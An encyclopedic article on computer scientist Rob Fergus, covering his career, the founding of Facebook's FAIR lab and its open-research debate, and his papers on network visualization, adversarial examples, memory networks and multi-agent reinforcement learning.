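# Rob Fergus: His Research, His Leadership of Meta's FAIR Lab and His Public Views on AI Risk

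## Career and the founding of Facebook AI Research

Rob Fergus is a British-American computer scientist and a professor at New York University (NYU). He works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of his early work was in computer vision, which tries to get machines to recognize what a photograph shows. In 2013 he helped Yann LeCun, an NYU colleague, set up Facebook's AI research laboratory, FAIR. He left for Google DeepMind in 2020, and in May 2025 Facebook, by then renamed Meta, brought him back to run FAIR.

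Fergus has said far less in public about the dangers of AI than LeCun, who argues about them often and at length. Fergus's views still matter because whoever runs FAIR has a large say in what its researchers study and publish. He has also worked at two rival companies, and in 2013 he co-wrote two papers directly relevant to AI safety, one on what image-recognition programs learn and one on how they fail. He and LeCun have worked together since at least 2009, so it is easy to mistake LeCun's opinions for his.

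### Object recognition and neural networks

Fergus studied engineering at Cambridge, earned a master's degree at the California Institute of Technology under Pietro Perona, and completed a doctorate at Oxford under Andrew Zisserman in 2005. His thesis, *Visual Object Category Recognition*, won prizes from the British Computer Society and the British Machine Vision Association, according to the CV he posted at New York University around 2008.

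The thesis dealt with recognizing categories of objects in photographs, such as identifying a motorbike that was in none of the pictures the program had learned from. At the time, Fergus described a category as a loose arrangement of parts, and his program learned those parts from photographs in which nobody had marked where the object was. A 2003 paper on this method, written with Perona and Zisserman, won the best-paper prize at a leading computer vision conference that had about 1,000 submissions. In later papers, he and his co-authors used pictures from Google's image search or tried to teach a program a new category from very few examples.

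From 2005 to 2007 he was a postdoctoral researcher with William Freeman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he worked on object recognition and on removing blur caused by camera shake from photographs. He then joined NYU as an assistant professor, in 2007 according to his CV or 2008 according to NYU's CILVR Lab. The CV is probably more reliable because it was written around that time. He and LeCun founded the CILVR (Computational Intelligence, Learning, Vision, and Robotics) Lab in 2009. His doctoral students at NYU included Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI; Matt Zeiler, who founded Clarifai; Denis Yarats, who co-founded Perplexity; and Alex Rives, who co-founded EvolutionaryScale.

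LeCun had spent his career on neural networks, which also became the basis of Fergus's later work. A neural network is a program made of many simple units stacked in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. With inputs x₁, x₂ and weights w₁, w₂, the sum is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, usually plus a constant. In one common design, the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Millions of these units in layers can perform extremely complicated computations, even though each one does very little.

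The brain inspired the design of neural networks. The Conversation's *Are you an expert in machine learning* described how the first layers of neurons in the visual cortex detect simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into the parts of objects. LeCun dislikes the comparison. He prefers to picture a black box with 500 million knobs (the network's weights), he told Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* in 2015.

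A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph, scores every label on its list (dog, bicycle, sunset), and outputs the label with the highest score.

Training sets the network's weights. They start out more or less random, so the first answers are worthless. The training program feeds in a photograph whose label is already known and measures how far the scores are from the right answer. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would shrink the error, and shifts each one slightly in the better direction. It repeats this for a very large number of photographs. Nobody writes down what a dog looks like. Whatever the network uses to recognize one is spread across its weights and is hard to identify. Networks are usually tested on generalization, meaning how well they do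 on photographs that were not in the training set.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a player in a video game, without correct labels. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, and sometimes receives a number called a reward, such as points in the game. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This is difficult because the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and because the agent may find a way to collect reward that its designers didn't intend.

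### How FAIR began

Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, wrote in 2018 that he had refused to create a research lab for his first five years at the company (quoted in *Where Facebook AI research moves next*, 2018). By 2013 neural networks were outperforming other methods, and Google had bought a company that Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto set up to exploit its advance in image recognition. The Conversation's writer saw Facebook's new lab as Mark Zuckerberg's response to that purchase.

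Published accounts date the founding of FAIR to September 2013, December 2013 or 2014. The first two dates refer to different events. In September, Salon's *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts* (2013) reported that an internal group of eight people, known as the AI team, had just started work on neural networks. It mentioned neither LeCun nor Fergus. On 9 December Facebook announced the research lab itself, with LeCun as director and sites in New York, London and Menlo Park, California. He was to start in January, according to AFP's *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013).

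That January start may be why Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab* gives the year as 2014, though it doesn't explain the date. Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) gives "late 2013". December 2013 is the best single date for the lab that Fergus helped to found, since September fits only the earlier team.

Accounts of Fergus's part in founding the lab differ. In the week of the announcement, The Conversation reported that Facebook had appointed two professors, LeCun and Fergus, to lead its new labs. AFP named only LeCun, and Meta's anniversary account credited LeCun and Zuckerberg with assembling the team and left Fergus out. Fergus is usually described as a co-founder, which seems fair because he was one of the two professors present from the start, but it should not be taken to mean that he and LeCun had equal authority. LeCun was the director, and nearly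 all the surviving explanations of how the lab should work are his.

By 2015 Fergus led the vision team at FAIR, then a lab of about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers. Facebook already used his team's work to tag people in photographs automatically. He told Popular Science that video was next, because much of it had no description and was in effect lost. In tests, the team's software could tell baseball from softball and rafting from kayaking. The magazine said an obvious commercial use would be to catch pornography and copyrighted material before it spread.

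### The open-research model

LeCun set terms for accepting the job. Over dinner at Zuckerberg's house, he explained how he thought a research lab should run, and in particular that it should practice open research, with its scientists publishing their findings for anyone to use, including rivals. He was told that openness was already in the company's DNA, and he liked that answer. Before he arrived, Srinivas Narayanan, the engineering manager who was helping to assemble the September team, had already told reporters that Facebook would make its more general research public.

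The lab published early and released code, data sets and tools "where possible", as Facebook put it on FAIR's fifth anniversary. The best known of these tools is PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training neural networks. A handful of FAIR researchers started it, and outside universities and companies then adopted it widely.

Many of the researchers also kept their university posts. "Rob Fergus and I do this with NYU," LeCun evidently wrote in a post comparing the arrangement to that of medical or law professors who also practice (Facebook, 2018). Staff continued to teach and supervise doctoral students, and Facebook paid millions of dollars to the universities it had hired from. The company put its offices where the professors already lived. "Basically you have to get the talent where it is," LeCun told reporters (Fortune, 2018).

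LeCun's reasons for openness were practical. In TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), he argued that scientists care about their influence on other scientists, and that the best of them will not join a company that forbids them to talk about their work. He also thought Facebook would gain very little from secrecy, since no lab is ever more than a few months ahead of another. In his view, the company was held back because nobody yet had the science for the products it wanted to build. He argued that open publication would speed up the whole field, and that Facebook could use the results more easily than a competitor because it had so many users.

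Fergus also described openness as a way to attract recruits. In September 2018 he said that he was spending most of his time recruiting, and that virtually everyone FAIR offered a job also had an offer from a company such as Google or Amazon. According to a CNBC article that NECN carried, he said FAIR tried to win them over with its ties to universities and to Facebook's product teams, and with its practice of releasing the code for the vast majority of its papers. These remarks don't show whether he also thought openness made AI safer.

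Joelle Pineau, who joined the lab in 2017 and later led it, argued in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Connections Through Open Research* that researchers hold their work to a higher standard of rigor, safety and privacy when they know the world will inspect it. She was not a founder, and her argument should not be attributed to the founders. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, reported that Schroepfer continued to judge FAIR by its effect on Facebook's products, but with more patience than he gave a product team.

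A lab that publishes its work openly cannot choose who uses it. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, described growing concern that freely available AI software would harm society. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 while people argued over fake news and other misuse. When OpenAI released the full version that November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent, according to Santa Clara University's *Open Source AI*.

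LeCun replied in 2023 that terrorists who wanted to wreak havoc with open AI would need a lot of money, enough skilled people and 2,000 GPUs (the chips that AI runs on) in a place where nobody could detect them. Benzinga quoted his remarks in *Here's Why Meta's Chief AI Scientist Is Not Worried About Open Source*. States might manage that, but he thought it was impossible to keep the technology from them anyway. He considered it a worse danger that regulation of open AI could leave a few companies in control of the whole industry. He gave this warning in a post aimed at Hinton and other worried researchers, which The Decoder covered in *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

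The point about GPUs applies best to someone who has to build a powerful model from scratch. It is much weaker once a company releases open weights, the learned numbers of a finished model, because the company has already paid for the training and anyone who downloads the model needs far less equipment to run or modify it. FAIR's early releases were mostly papers, code and data. Meta released Llama, its large language model, in 2023, three years after Fergus left, so the practice he helped start was much more limited than the one LeCun was defending by then.

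Some evidence supported LeCun's position. A group of researchers who reviewed the question found very little evidence that openly released language models helped bad actors more than closed models or non-AI tools did, according to Princeton Engineering (2024). But they were judging the models of 2023 and early 2024, and OpenAI's worry in 2019 was about what better models would make possible. Fergus appears not to have publicly answered the misuse objection in these years.

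### Google DeepMind, 2020 to 2025

In June 2020 Fergus moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and FAIR's direct rival, to lead a new team in New York. In early 2021 CNBC counted between 10 and 15 people on the team from their LinkedIn profiles, compared with about 1,000 at DeepMind worldwide. He continued to divide his time between the company and NYU, much as he had at Facebook, and was a research director by the time he left.

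Fergus kept publishing, although CNBC noted that DeepMind had not always released the code behind its papers. His 2024 and 2025 papers listed in ML Anthology's *Fergus, Rob* cover how language models look up information, how to train them to write code as a series of edits, and how to make training methods more efficient. One of them, *Cambrian-1*, studies models that handle both pictures and text, and its title describes the work as "fully open".

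## Two 2013 papers on what image networks learn and how they fail

In the last two months of 2013, while Facebook was setting up FAIR, Fergus co-wrote two papers about networks that recognize images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found a way to picture what the inner layers of a network respond to. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a network with excellent test scores will mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Fergus is the second author of the first paper, after his doctoral student Matt Zeiler, and the last of seven authors on the second, whose first author, Christian Szegedy, worked at Google. Neither paper states who did what, so this section credits the findings to all the authors jointly.

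### Single units and random mixtures

Szegedy's group began with interpretability, the study of what a trained network's internal parts represent. A layer of 100 units turns an image into a list of 100 numbers, one from each unit. Earlier researchers had tried to work out what a unit represented by collecting the images that produced its highest numbers. If those images all had a round stroke at the bottom, they concluded that the unit detected round strokes.

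Szegedy and colleagues ran this procedure and then repeated it with random mixtures of units. If φ(x) is the layer's list of numbers for image x, studying unit i means ranking images by φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. For a random mixture, they replaced eᵢ with a random list v. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the top images for a random mixture also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left. The same happened with AlexNet, the Toronto group's network, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories.

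"Intriguing properties of neural networks" concludes that meaning lies in the layer as a whole and that single units are not special. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion, since it consists of rows of images that look as if they belong together, with no score for how well they do. But it does count against assigning a meaning to a unit just because the images that activate it most strongly look alike, since the same is true of a random mixture of units.

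The paper lists Fergus's own work with Zeiler among the earlier studies of single units, and describes such studies as having "relatively little utility beyond confirming certain intuitions". This was a little awkward for Fergus, because a month before, he and Zeiler had used pictures of inner features to design a better network.

### Adversarial examples

The paper is much better known for its other finding. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the researchers looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f answer l:

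minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The vector r holds one number for each of the m pixel values, and ‖r‖₂ is its length (the square root of the sum of the squares). The last condition keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, the darkest and brightest values allowed. This problem is too hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so the researchers instead minimized c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is large when the network gives label l a low score. They searched for a value of c that gave a small change and still changed the network's answer. Training adjusts the network's weights, but this search keeps them fixed and adjusts the pixels.

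They tried this on several small networks for MNIST, on AlexNet, and on QuocNet, a network of about a billion weights that had learned from some ten million unlabeled YouTube images. It worked on every image they tried. They got AlexNet to label a randomly chosen set of photographs "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel over 64 examples, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. They called the altered images adversarial examples, a name still in use. They were not the only ones to find the problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues alongside theirs.

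On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misread 1.64% of the test digits. Deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel were enough to reduce its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise did far less harm. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person, accuracy was 51%.

One might expect the trick to depend on the quirks of one network. To check, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. They made adversarial examples against one of them and showed the same images to the others. These are the error rates:

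| Change to the test digits | Network it was made for | Different layer sizes, same half of the data | Same layer sizes, other half of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful change (average size 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

All three networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits. The smallest alterations modestly increased errors in a network trained on other data, and larger ones increased them substantially. This is a security risk because an attacker could develop altered images on their own network and then use them against someone else's.

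"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" also gives upper limits on how much a small change can grow as it passes through a network. At each layer k, a change of length ‖r‖ in the input produces a change of length at most Lₖ‖r‖ in the output. For a layer that multiplies its input by a grid of weights W and sets negative results to zero, Lₖ is at most the largest factor by which W can stretch any input. In AlexNet these limits ranged from 2.75, for the first layer, to 11, for the fifth. Multiplying the limits for all eight layers gives about 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalization steps. The paper notes that a large limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, while a small enough one would rule them out. It suggests penalizing large values of Lₖ during training.

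### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain why a network that generalizes well can fail on images almost identical to its test images. They guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny "pockets" among the possible images. The pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never includes an image from one, yet so densely scattered that nearly every image has one close by, much as every number on a line has a fraction close by. They admitted that they did not know how common the pockets were.

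Two of the seven authors, Goodfellow and Szegedy, gave up this explanation within about a year. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), they and Shlens argued that networks fail because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. For example, a unit might have 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1. If every input with a weight of 1 rises by 0.01 and every input with a weight of −1 falls by 0.01, each change adds 0.01 to the sum. The output then shifts by 0.01 × 1 × 1,000 = 10, although no input has moved by more than 0.01. In general the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. An image has many thousands of inputs, so the shift can be large. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the 1,000-input example would be about 0.3, which would explain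 why noise does so little.

The argument led to a quick method of attack. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then shifts each pixel that way by the same small amount, ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Because the method was so fast, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training, which the 2013 group had managed only on a small scale. This training cut the error rate on altered digits to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

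They also had direct evidence against pockets. As they pushed an image further in a harmful direction, the wrong answers continued over a wide, unbroken range. Their explanation also accounted for transfer, since networks trained for the same task learn similar weights and the same direction should hurt all of them. Extreme nonlinearity couldn't explain one of the 2013 results, in which an average change of 0.062 defeated an MNIST classifier with no hidden layers.

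*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation too. It follows the line from an image to its adversarial version and finds that this line crosses many boundaries where the network's response changes slope, more than a line in a random direction does. That rules out the strict claim that the network is linear around each image, but not the looser claim that it is roughly linear, because the response can still rise steadily across many short linear pieces. Goodfellow's group had conceded from the start that linearity did not explain every mistake that networks share.

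Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks learn such exploitable weights because photographs contain patterns that predict the label but that people can't see and a tiny change can reverse. They took small photographs in ten classes, picked a new label for each at random, and altered each photograph very slightly so that an ordinary network gave it the new label. Then they trained a fresh network on the altered photographs with the new labels. To a person, nearly the whole training set would look mislabeled. The fresh network still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every photograph in a class the same wrong label, so that a network relying on the visible content would learn the wrong answers. The network still got 43.7% right.

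This is strong evidence that the tiny alterations carry usable information about real photographs. On this view, the network responds to them because it was trained to use anything that raises accuracy. It's less clear how separate these fragile patterns are from the ones people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are entangled with recognizable patterns and only look meaningless in isolation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn a good general description of images from them alone.

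The argument was still going on in 2026, when *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separated examples that exploit fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in a particular network's weights. Ilyas's group had allowed for both kinds, and cited examples that Preetum Nakkiran had built without using fragile patterns. If both occur, removing the fragile patterns from the training data would make a network harder to fool but would not remove its bugs.

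### Turning a unit's activity back into pixels

Zeiler and Fergus had a more practical aim. They thought that until someone knew why image networks worked, researchers could improve them only by trial and error. These networks, including AlexNet, are convolutional, which means they slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and record how strongly each spot matches it. The resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. The network then sets negative numbers to zero and, in some layers, keeps only the largest number in each small neighborhood, which is called max-pooling. Later layers repeat these steps on the feature maps from earlier layers.

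Their method, the deconvolutional network or "deconvnet", runs these operations backward:

1. Put a photograph through the trained network and note, at every max-pooling step, which position held the largest number. They called these notes "switches".
2. Choose one activation in a feature map and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back in the position that its switch recorded.
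4. Set any negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to estimate the activity in the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels.

They did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map they examined, and showed the matching pieces of the photographs alongside. The second layer responded to corners and to edges with particular colors. The third responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. The fourth responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

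To test whether the network recognized an object or just relied on its surroundings, they also slid a gray square across a photograph and recorded the correct label's score at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the score for "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture was still visible, the network labeled the image "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel lowered the correct label's score the most. A picture of what most activates a feature map therefore doesn't always show what determines the label.

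Zeiler and Fergus then used the pictures to improve AlexNet's design. Its first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse detail, with little in between, and its second layer showed artifacts that they traced to the first-layer filters moving four pixels at a time. They shrank these filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. On ImageNet's validation images, the right label was missing from the five best guesses 18.1% of the time for their copy of AlexNet and 16.5% for the new network. On the test images, this error rate was 16.4% for five AlexNets combined, 15.3% for five of the new networks, and 14.8% for those five plus a sixth with larger middle layers.

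The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures, because the new network also had fuller connections in its middle layers. Still, Zeiler and Fergus had found a specific fault by looking at the pictures, and the network improved when they fixed it. The result was the best published at the time, though entries in the 2013 ImageNet competition had beaten it before the paper was final. The design became known as ZFNet, after their initials. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) presents it as a break from a period when people improved such networks mainly by trial and error.

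What the network had learned also helped it classify images from another dataset. Zeiler and Fergus retrained only its last layer on Caltech-101, a set of 101 object categories from Fergus's earlier work with Fei-Fei Li and Pietro Perona. With 30 training images per category, its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 46.5% for a network of the same design trained from scratch on those images.

### Do the pictures show what the network learned?

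A picture can look convincing but reveal little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. A picture that explains what the network learned should degrade. The pictures from one popular method, guided backpropagation, showed no change, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that learns nothing. Guided backpropagation derives from the deconvnet. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced it after finding that the deconvnet did not always work well in networks without max-pooling.

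Adebayo's group did not test the deconvnet, but Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) did in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. When they applied it to networks with random weights, it produced noise if the network had no max-pooling but a recognizable cat if it did, because the switches had recorded where things were in the photograph. In a trained network, the picture hardly changed when they asked about a different label. It also stayed almost the same for an adversarial example, a panda altered so that the network classified it as a busby (a fur hat). *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) also lists the deconvnet among the methods that fail the random-weights test.

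So the criticism does apply to Zeiler and Fergus's method, at least when people use it to explain why a network chose a label. In 2013 they mainly used it to picture inner feature maps, and the trained weights determined which nine photographs activated each map most. The finding that one map responds to dog faces doesn't depend on the projections. The more specific claim, that a projection picks out the part of the photograph that matters, is more vulnerable to the criticism. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that each projection resembles a piece of the original image because of the switches, but they also showed a few cases in which covering that region of the photograph reduced the feature map's activity.

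Some researchers think the random-weights test is too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation does as well as the unmodified method on redesigned versions of the test. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue that such pictures can show which information from the image the network is using, even if they barely change when the weights are randomized. Their theory covers guided backpropagation and several related methods, but they do not explicitly extend it to the deconvnet. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, counts the deconvnet's fairly sharp pictures as a strength but faults it for breaking a basic rule that any input whose change alters the answer should get some of the credit.

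The gray-square test uses only the network's outputs before and after part of the image is covered. Sixt and colleagues note that methods of this kind do not share the deconvnet's fault, though they may have others.

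## Research on agents that remember, communicate and generalize

After 2013, Fergus increasingly worked on programs that look up stored information or act over many steps, and he did much of this work at FAIR. Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per photograph, an agent in a game has to remember what it saw earlier, handle places it never saw in training, and sometimes coordinate with other agents. Fergus is the last author of most of these papers, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

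### Looking up an answer in memory

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a network that answers questions about a short story. In one story, Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops it. The question is where the apple is. No single sentence contains the answer, so the network has to combine the sentence about dropping the apple with the one about where Sam went. It works like this:

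1. Turn each sentence i into two lists of numbers, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for reading out, and turn the question into a list u.
2. Score each sentence by multiplying u and mᵢ entry by entry and adding up the results (u·mᵢ).
3. Convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax formula pᵢ = exp(u·mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·mⱼ). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
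4. Read out the weighted sum o = Σ pᵢcᵢ, which consists mostly of the best-matching sentences.
5. Add o to u and search again with the result. Each search is a "hop", and the standard model makes three.
6. After the last hop, score every word in the vocabulary and answer with the highest.

An earlier memory network picked the single best match at each step. Training could not adjust the network through this all-or-nothing choice, so people had to mark which sentences mattered for each question. The new network used softmax weights, which change smoothly, so it could learn from questions and answers alone.

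The researchers tested the network on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of artificial question with a vocabulary of 177 words. With 1,000 training questions of each kind, the network got 12.6% wrong, compared with 6.7% for the earlier network, which was trained with the marked sentences. With 10,000, the error rates were 4.2% and 3.2%. Repeating the search reduced the error rate on questions that needed two facts from 62.0% with one hop to 15.6% with two and 14.0% with three. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the researchers trained each model ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

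Today's language models do nearly the same calculation. They are transformers, a design Google researchers published in 2017, and engineers now call u, mᵢ and cᵢ the query, the key and the value. The memory network uses only the question as a query and leaves the stored sentences unchanged. In a transformer every word has its own query, so every word's list of numbers changes from layer to layer, and each layer runs many searches in parallel.

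Fergus and his co-authors described their network as an extension of a translation system by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, which already used attention, the general name for this kind of weighted lookup. That system searched the words of one sentence once for each word it produced. In *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019), Chaudhari and Mithal see the advance as the move from a single sequence to a large store of facts. *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes the memory network as a stack of identical attention systems, which also roughly describes a transformer.

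### Agents that learn what to tell each other

Engineers who build teams of robots usually decide in advance what the robots will send one another, such as their position and distance from the ball. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, let training decide. In their design, CommNet, each agent's network turns what the agent observes into a list of numbers h, and each agent then receives the average of the other agents' lists. For agent j in a group of J:

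cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) × Σ hₖ, summed over every agent k except j

If three agents each hold one number, 2, 4 and 9, the first receives the average of the other two, (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5. Each agent combines what it received with its own number, the exchange repeats, and then all the agents act. Averaging is a smooth operation, so when one agent makes a mistake, training can also adjust what the others sent to it.

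The simplest test was a game in which five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 500, each had to pull a different one of five levers knowing only their own identity number. CommNet agents trained by reinforcement learning pulled 94% of the five levers on average. Agents that could not communicate pulled 59%, which is worse than the roughly 67% expected from choosing levers at random.

CommNet also helped simulated cars cross a junction when each could see only the squares next to it. In the best version, 1.6% of runs had a collision, compared with 9.4% for cars that did not communicate. The benefit was much smaller on a harder map with four connected junctions, where the collision rate was 22.5% with communication and 26.9% without. Most messages were close to zero, which suggests that the agents mostly stayed quiet. Because the design assumes that all agents share one reward, the experiment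 did not test whether agents with conflicting goals would communicate honestly. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, credits CommNet as the basis for later methods such as IC3Net.

### Alice and Bob

Reinforcement learning is slow when rewards are rare, because an agent that acts at random may almost never reach one. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave the agent something to practice in the meantime. They trained two policies, Alice and Bob, which take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In one version Bob must undo what Alice did, and in the other the environment resets and Bob must reach the state where Alice stopped. Their rewards are:

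R_B = −γ × t_B

R_A = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A and t_B are the number of steps Alice and Bob take, and γ scales the rewards. With γ = 0.1, if Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Alice earns 0.1 × (12 − 5) = 0.7 and Bob loses 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. Bob therefore does best by finishing quickly, and Alice does best by setting tasks that take Bob longer than they took Alice.

The −t_A term stops Alice from simply setting very long tasks. If Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps left in the time limit after Alice's turn. With a limit of 80 steps, Alice's reward is 0.1 × (75 − 5) = 7 when Bob fails a task that took her 5 steps, but only 0.1 × (50 − 30) = 2 when he fails one that took her 30. Her reward is therefore highest for the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. Once Bob learns it, Alice has to find something slightly harder, so the tasks form a curriculum without anyone having to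 write one. In a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice at first touched nothing, then used one object, and later set tasks that involved two and then three.

The paper also argues that in a world with a finite number of states, predictable outcomes and moves that Bob can fully undo or repeat, this process can end only when Bob knows the fastest route between any two states. Suppose Alice and Bob have reached a point where neither can gain by changing alone. If Alice still earned something on a task, Bob would be slower than necessary there and could improve, so Alice must earn nothing. If Bob were slow on some task that Alice never set, Alice could start setting it and earn a reward. The argument doesn't guarantee that training will reach that point.

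Self-play sped up learning in several games. With self-play, a simulated worm that had to swim toward green apples and away from bombs earned rewards sooner than with two leading exploration methods, although its final score was about the same as with one of them. In the strategy game StarCraft, self-play helped an agent learn faster how to build soldiers, and the agent's final score was higher than with a method that rewards visiting unfamiliar states. These comparisons count only practice on the real task, not the Alice-and-Bob episodes.

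The method fails in a world that the program can neither reverse nor reset. It also depends on whether Alice's tasks resemble the real one. In the maze, the real task always started with the light off, so Bob needed practice at turning it on. When the light was usually on at the start of self-play, Bob got that practice by undoing Alice's actions but not by repeating them, and only the undoing version worked well. David Held and colleagues argued that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar's group replied that instability would require Bob's policy to jump suddenly relative to Alice's, which they thought unlikely.

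### Playing levels the agent has never seen

An agent can also do well by memorizing the places where it trained. Procgen, a set of 16 video games with levels generated by a program, makes this easy to measure. A game's levels differ in background, layout and color but have the same goal. Researchers train an agent on 200 levels of each game, then test it on levels drawn from the game's full range.

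One remedy comes from image classification, where programmers crop, rotate or recolor the training pictures so that a network learns to ignore such changes. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can interfere with PPO, a common method for training agents. PPO compares how likely an action is under the new policy with how likely it was under the old one, and the comparison becomes inaccurate if the program alters the image for the new policy only. For example, an unchanged policy might jump with probability 0.5 on the original image and 0.1 on a gray copy. The ratio should be 1, but PPO would calculate 0.2.

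Their method, DrAC, leaves PPO's main calculation on the original images and adds two penalties. For a situation s and its altered image f(s):

G_π = KL[π(a|s) ‖ π(a|f(s))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))²

The policy π gives the probability of each action a, and the value function V estimates the reward still to come. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. DrAC maximizes PPO's usual objective minus α × (G_π + G_V), where α sets the strength of the penalties G_π and G_V. These penalties lower the objective if altering the picture changes the agent's action probabilities or its estimate of future reward.

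Which alterations are safe depends on the game, since flipping the image also swaps left and right. A version called UCB-DrAC chooses among eight of them during training, favoring those that have recently led to high scores while still trying the ones it has used least. These are the average scores across the 16 games, with PPO's score set to 100:

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
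| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Best alteration for each game, no penalties | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| Best alteration, policy penalty only | 117.7 | 126.6 |
| Best alteration, value penalty only | 108.2 | 115.4 |
| Best alteration, both penalties (DrAC) | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| Automatic choice, both penalties (UCB-DrAC) | 118.9 | 139.7 |

Most of the gain on new levels came from altering the images. The penalties added about 7 points, less than the standard deviation of 9 to 11 points across ten training runs. The median gain for UCB-DrAC was only 18.5%, so a few games must have improved far more than the rest.

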